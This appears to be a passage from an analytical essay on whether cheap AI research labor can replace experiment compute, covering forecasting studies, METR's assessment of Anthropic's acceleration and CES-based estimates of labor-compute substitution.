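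The researcher had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, so a model could often win by suggesting almost anything else. Favaro and Clark say this isn't a like-for-like comparison. They report in a footnote that in the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If the 20% also holds for Mythos Preview, the model would beat researchers overall only if more than 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours. If half were detours and half were strong choices, it would win about 42% of the time.

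The judge is another weakness, because it had the result of the researcher's choice but had to predict the result of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. It may also favor Claude's writing style, although the 20% figure shows that it doesn't always prefer the model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

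Even a model worse than the researchers on average could save compute if it warned them about detours without raising too many false alarms on good decisions. The 20% figure suggests that researchers who always followed the model's advice would do worse. Favaro and Clark think people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends.

### Learning from results and the drift toward simple ideas

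An AI system that sees the results of its experiments can revise its judgment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which models propose ideas and write the code, and a cluster runs the experiments. The system worked on two problems: training a small language model, in a task based on the NanoGPT speedrun, and using reinforcement learning to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics.

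The first method was an evolutionary search. In each round, the model saw earlier results, then combined successful ideas or proposed new ones. With GPT-5 and 240 ideas tested per method, the search did better than proposing all the ideas without feedback and keeping the best.

After ten rounds, the best search on the language-model problem cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. Human contributors to the public speedrun had reached 2.1 minutes by then. On the mathematics problem, the best search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search continued, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon leveled off.

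During these searches, the models proposed many changes to the algorithms as well as new settings. But when Si and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, using reinforcement learning to reward it for how well they performed, its average result improved and its best result did not. This was because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement. Its reasoning before each answer also became shorter.

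A likely reason is that training rewards a high average score. Suppose a simple change always works and brings accuracy to 50%. An ambitious change brings it to 70%, but its code runs correctly only one time in three, and a failed run scores zero. The ambitious change averages about 23%, so training steers the model away from it, even though a lab needs only one success to adopt the better method.

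Scarce compute can't explain this drift, since every idea on a given problem had the same training time, and more compute wouldn't prevent it. A lab that trains its AI researchers on the average result of their experiments could teach them to avoid difficult ideas. It would do better to reward the best result in each batch or add a reward for variety.

Feedback from small experiments can also mislead. Favaro and Clark describe Claude agents that looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute, but their method didn't carry over well to production-scale models.

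### Agents that think more and run less

Zheng and colleagues came closest to comparing extra thinking with extra runs. They started from AIDE, an existing agent that writes a program, runs it and uses the result to write the next one. Their version, FOREAGENT, writes ten candidates at a time, forecasts which is best and runs only that one. It acts on a forecast only if the stated confidence is at least 70%.

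Both agents had up to 12 hours for each of five scientific tasks, such as detecting cancer in tissue images. FOREAGENT reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time, considered 3.2 times as many candidates, and beat about 6% more of the people who had entered the original competitions. Two of the five tasks were not in the data on forecasts, so its success wasn't limited to familiar problems.

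Five tasks is a small sample. The 12-hour limit applies to time rather than compute, so the comparison doesn't show how many chips the extra forecasts used. For programs that take hours to train, the forecasts were probably a small part of the total compute.

Reasoning before each forecast, instead of answering immediately, also raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 55.9% to 61.3% on a smaller set of pairs. Adding a written analysis of the data helped about as much, raising accuracy from 56.7% when the model saw only the task and the code to 61.3%. Producing that analysis took a short program and a quick human check, much less than a training run requires.

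But more reasoning doesn't always help. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before each forecast, its accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 77.0% when it learned from the outcomes alone. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was often unsound, because GPT-4.1 had written it when its forecasts were still close to chance.

### Progress per dollar

An agent with poor judgment can make up for it by running more experiments if they are cheap. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that counts spending on both thinking and experiments. This measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

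For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, to cut training time by 1%. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300, while the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were zero. With $10,000, the most METR spent on a run, a person would have cut training time by about 4%, compared with about 1.5% for Opus 4.8. People have put a total of about $250,000 of labor into the speedrun.

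These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a 1% gain costs $1,000 and $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR's figure may be too low because it leaves out work by other researchers that inspired some of the contributions.

A lab might hope to run a $3,000 agent many times and collect the same gain each time. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model explains why it can't: like a robot that reaches only the lower branches, the agent runs out of improvements it can find. Let s be the share of improvements within its reach, H and G the spending on humans and agents, and h and g the rates at which each finds improvements. The share still to be found is

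s × e^(−hH − gG) + (1 − s) × e^(−hH).

Suppose the agent can find half of all improvements, and each $1,000 spent on it yields 80% of those it can still find. The first $1,000 yields 40% of all improvements, the second 8% and the third less than 2%. If each $1,000 spent on people yields 20% of all remaining improvements, spending the second $1,000 on them would yield 12%, so the lab should switch to people after the first $1,000.

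Better forecasts would let the agent search the lower branches faster. If they doubled g, the agent would find 48% instead of 40% with the first $1,000, but it could still never find more than half. To raise that limit, it would have to recognize kinds of good ideas that it now misses. Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents and people search at random within their reach, and they aren't sure how much would change if searchers could direct their attention.

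The model also explains why agents do much better on code that nobody has optimized. In another test, Anthropic asks each of its new AI models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. According to Favaro and Clark, Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the original program is, and speedrun contributors had already found most of the easy improvements to their code.

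In this model, each new generation of agents makes rapid progress that soon runs out, and a more capable generation can then make advances the previous one couldn't. METR's July results may therefore be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

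METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model helps people. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. No one worked without AI, and everyone had the same fixed goal.

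Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems could become very good at optimizing toward a fixed goal without improving as much at other kinds of research. A shortage of human judgment could then hold back progress. Participants in the speedrun and the pilot could measure each change quickly. There is little public evidence on how well AI systems choose between ideas that can't be tested quickly, such as two architectures that each need a $100 million test.

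## What AI companies have done as AI labor became cheap

In the second half of 2026, METR sent staff into Anthropic to measure how much AI had sped up the company's research, and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

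Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the evidence most likely to show whether labor has been replacing experiments. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

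### A doubled pace of progress

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on which models METR counts and how it fits the trend, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks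 than other companies' models. METR settled on "around twice" and said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI systems couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by themselves to the most important parts of model training, and people were still directing the work.

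Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That could mean Anthropic's researchers now need fewer experiments for the same progress. It could also mean Anthropic expects to have enough chips for all the experiments it wants to run, in which case the finding would not be evidence either way on whether labor can replace compute. The redacted analysis might show which explanation is right.

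AECI scores also can't show which ideas Anthropic tested, because a lab could get the same rise from one better architecture or from hundreds of small improvements.

### What researchers do with the extra labor

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI system, summarizes a post by Tadepalli that quotes a few remarks from METR's interviews. According to this summary, one Anthropic researcher said that people can propose ten ideas and see what works. Another said that Claude lets them run many more experiments at once. A third said that ideas and compute still limit their work but code no longer does.

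None of these remarks mentions more theory, closer analysis of old runs or more careful experiment design. That omission is only weak evidence that such work is rare, because the remarks come from a post about compute, which would likely quote people talking about experiments.

The remarks fit Anthropic's report in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. So the labor that has become cheapest is preparing and running tests, which increases the demand for experiment compute. Deciding which ideas are worth testing could reduce that demand, but it still depends more on people.

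Testing ten ideas at once can be a sensible use of compute if each test is small. Suppose one idea in ten works, a success is worth $50,000, and each run costs $1,000. Testing all ten ideas then brings an expected profit of $40,000. A researcher could instead test only the ideas approved by a forecaster that judges both good and bad ideas correctly 77% of the time. On average, 2.8 ideas would pass and 0.77 of them would work, for a profit of about $36,000. Filtering earns less because the good ideas it rejects are worth more than the seven runs it saves.

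When a run costs $4,000, testing everything brings in $10,000, while filtering first brings in about $27,000. The two methods do equally well when a run costs about 3% of what a success is worth. So a researcher who tries everything at small scale may still be as careful as before about large experiments.

Anthropic's Science of Scaling team specializes in that kind of care. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, spoke to Air Street Press. If AI labor is replacing large experiments at Anthropic, a team like this one should be working differently, for instance by doing fewer large runs for each decision.

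Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but progress sped up by much less. Some of the extra code was probably worth less than the code people used to write by hand, and a shortage of something else, such as good ideas or chips, may have limited the value of the rest.

### How productive researchers must have become

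If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made each researcher much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this productivity gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, so the first step is to separate the two. Suppose each used to contribute half of a year's progress. If total progress doubles while training compute contributes the same amount as before, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as they did. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds of the total, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes.

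The second step is to estimate how much labor the speed-up in algorithms requires. Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weights and sets σ to 1, so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold. Greenblatt gives labor a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, which lowers the required increase slightly. A lower σ raises it. The table shows how much labor a lab would need if its experiment compute had stayed on its earlier trend.

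| Speed-up in algorithms | Equal weights, σ = 1 | Greenblatt's weights, σ = 1 | Greenblatt's weights, σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.4 | 13 |

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs even more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as productive. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

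Such reports may overstate the gains. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI systems if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's later estimate.

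Even if staff are right about the factor of 12, that number isn't enough to determine σ. With Greenblatt's weights and experiment compute on its earlier trend, 12 times the labor would make algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast if σ = 1 and 2.9 times as fast if σ = 0.71. The 2.9 figure is closer to what Cotra infers from METR's data, but 3.9 could fit just as well if ideas have become harder to find in the past year.

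The acceleration counts against the strictest version of the skeptics' view. With σ = 0.71 and a weight of 0.75 on compute, unlimited labor could raise research effort only 2.1-fold, yet Anthropic's algorithms seem to be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. A skeptic could still argue that Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute faster than before, as Tadepalli thinks it did.

### Whether extra compute explains the acceleration

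METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that experiment compute is a different input. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to

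labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

The marginal value of compute is then proportional to (labor ÷ compute)^0.55. If AI doubles labor, this value rises by 46%. A lab that can buy compute at a constant price should keep buying until the marginal value returns to its original level, which happens when compute has also doubled. Progress is then twice as fast, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

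METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, and leaves the other 20% to causes outside the model. These are the figures in Barlark's summary, and the arithmetic is correct.

The argument holds for any σ, because the marginal value of compute in a CES function depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. A lab that pays a constant price for compute will therefore always restore the old ratio. Tadepalli's result would also hold if labor and compute were good substitutes, so it isn't evidence that they are complements.

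This depends heavily on the price of compute staying constant. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that this assumption is probably false. A lab gets more experiment compute by buying chips or by diverting them from training runs and paying customers. Each additional chip is likely to cost more than the last. Using Greenblatt's weights and σ = 1, the table shows how AI's share changes if the cost of one more unit of compute rises by a given factor each time the lab doubles its compute.

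| Cost factor for each doubling of compute | AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant cost) | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 72% | 57% |
| 2 | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 85% | 68% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli's defense is that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. This matches the middle column, which leaves out the fifth of the acceleration that has other causes. But the claim that AI's share is below half uses the last column, and it no longer holds if the cost rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. A company competing for scarce chips may well face a steeper rise. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share falls again, and Barlark reports that it then stays under 75% of the joint effect even when the cost rises fourfold.

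The model also assumes that Anthropic could increase its total spending. With a fixed budget and σ = 1, a lab would split its spending between staff and chips the same way no matter how productive its staff became, so it would buy no extra compute. Anthropic's budget did grow, since it spent at least as much on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

However, growth in compute alone isn't enough, because METR measured acceleration and compute was already growing before AI became useful. If Anthropic's experiment compute had been tripling each year, it would have had to grow sixfold in the past year to reach twice its trend. The public figures are too coarse to show whether it did. Tadepalli infers that it did from the company's incentives, and would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't constantly reconsider how they allocate compute. In the model, AI would account for 80%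 of the joint effect if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment. If labor doubled, that would mean raising compute about 24% above its trend instead of 100%.

How much of a speedup to credit to AI also depends on whether AI gets credit for the compute a lab buys because of it. Suppose AI doubles labor and the lab responds by doubling compute, so that progress goes twice as fast. The extra labor alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.37 times as fast. But the lab wouldn't have bought the extra compute without AI, so AI could also get credit for the entire increase. Barlark says Tadepalli considers this a possible explanation of METR's 80%. The relevant figure for whether labor can replace experiments is 1.46, because it excludes the effect of the extra compute.

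If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic's purchases, the company had little new reason to favor ideas that take little compute to test, because its labor and compute would have grown together and kept the same relative value. When labor grows but compute is hard to get, compute becomes more valuable relative to labor. Suppose AI raises labor fivefold and the unit price of compute doubles each time a company doubles the amount it buys. The company should then buy only 1.8 times as much compute, and at σ = 1 a unit of compute becomes 2.8 times as valuable relative to a unit of labor. The pressure to favor ideas that need little compute therefore depends on how fast labs can add chips as well as on how fast labor grows.

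Tadepalli argues that a large role for experiment compute strengthens the case for limiting it through regulation. With Greenblatt's weights and σ = 1, halving a lab's experiment compute would slow its software progress by 27%. If labor were a much better substitute for compute, a lab could use it to make up for more of the loss.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. By Cotra's description, capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks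 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed an early warning threshold.

The pace of progress is now 1.9 times its old level. On Tadepalli's figures, AI would account for only about 0.4 of that 0.9 increase, and compute and other causes would account for the rest. This would weaken the company's case that AI alone had doubled its progress.

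### How labs divide their chips

How labs divide their chips between AI thinking and experiments also shows how they use abundant labor. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less.

During this growth, AI systems were becoming able to do work they couldn't do before, and a lab will give them chips for that work even if it isn't replacing any experiments. So the growth doesn't by itself show that σ is above 1 or that OpenAI was replacing experiments with thinking.

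Suppose research consists of many tasks plus experiments, all combined with σ = 1. The lab then divides its chips between experiments and the tasks AI can do in proportion to their weights, and people do the remaining tasks. With Greenblatt's weights, AI labor gets about 0.12% of the chips if AI can do 0.1% of the labor, and about 12% if AI can do 11% of it six months later. That share rises almost 100-fold even though σ is constant, meaning labor has not become a better substitute for experiments.

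Coding inference also replaces human work. When an AI system writes the code for an experiment, the lab saves an engineer's time but still has to run the experiment. OpenAI's figure would be better evidence that AI labor is replacing experiment compute if the company also reported running fewer experiments for each improvement it adopted.

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 cover more than one use of compute. It published them with measurements of how much of its AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee those systems. It cautioned that the figures would probably change if AI companies coordinated to slow down. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one July week, which happens to match the figure at the end of the example.

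If all of that compute went to inference, then assuming σ = 1 and Greenblatt's weights, AI was doing about 11% of the research labor, measured by its importance. Under the same assumptions, AI would need 38% of the chips for inference to do half of the labor. If AI was really doing half, a 12% share would suggest that σ is below 1, with AI thinking taking so little compute that the lab needed few chips for it. But the 12% may include experiments that AI systems ran, so the share used for thinking could be even lower. One week's data also can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

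Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned an outside check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would not have distinguished compute used for thinking from compute used for experiments, or small tests from large ones.

A lab would have to report its experiments by size to show whether ideas that take little compute to test are crowding out ideas that take a lot. For example, it could report the share of experiment compute that goes to runs more than a tenth the size of its biggest training run. If that share fell as AI labor grew, either the lab would be neglecting compute-heavy ideas or it would have found ways to test them with smaller runs.

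### How many large experiments a lab can afford

Statements from Anthropic's leadership suggest that compute limits research even though labor has become abundant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also wrote that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent gains in capability.

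These statements are compatible, because a lab can use a lot of compute to find better algorithms. But the first isn't strong evidence that labor is a poor substitute for compute, because abundant labor makes compute more valuable at any finite σ.

Kaplan's figures for training compute are more informative. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Near-frontier experiments need less compute when training runs are smaller.

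A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of that speed and cost $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic's R&D compute spending in the first half of 2026, about $4.5 billion or more, would have paid for about 30 runs of that size, or about 130 runs a quarter as large. That budget also had to cover the final runs, smaller experiments and AI systems doing research. Still, if Anthropic's largest runs were near this size, it could have afforded a fair number of large tests.

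Whitfill and Wu's one-third ratio implied a research budget too small for even one full-size experiment. With room for dozens, a lab doesn't have to drop every compute-heavy idea when AI researchers fill its queue with small ones. But if Anthropic trained its next models with ten times the compute at the same price per operation, the same research budget would pay for only about three full-size experiments in six months.
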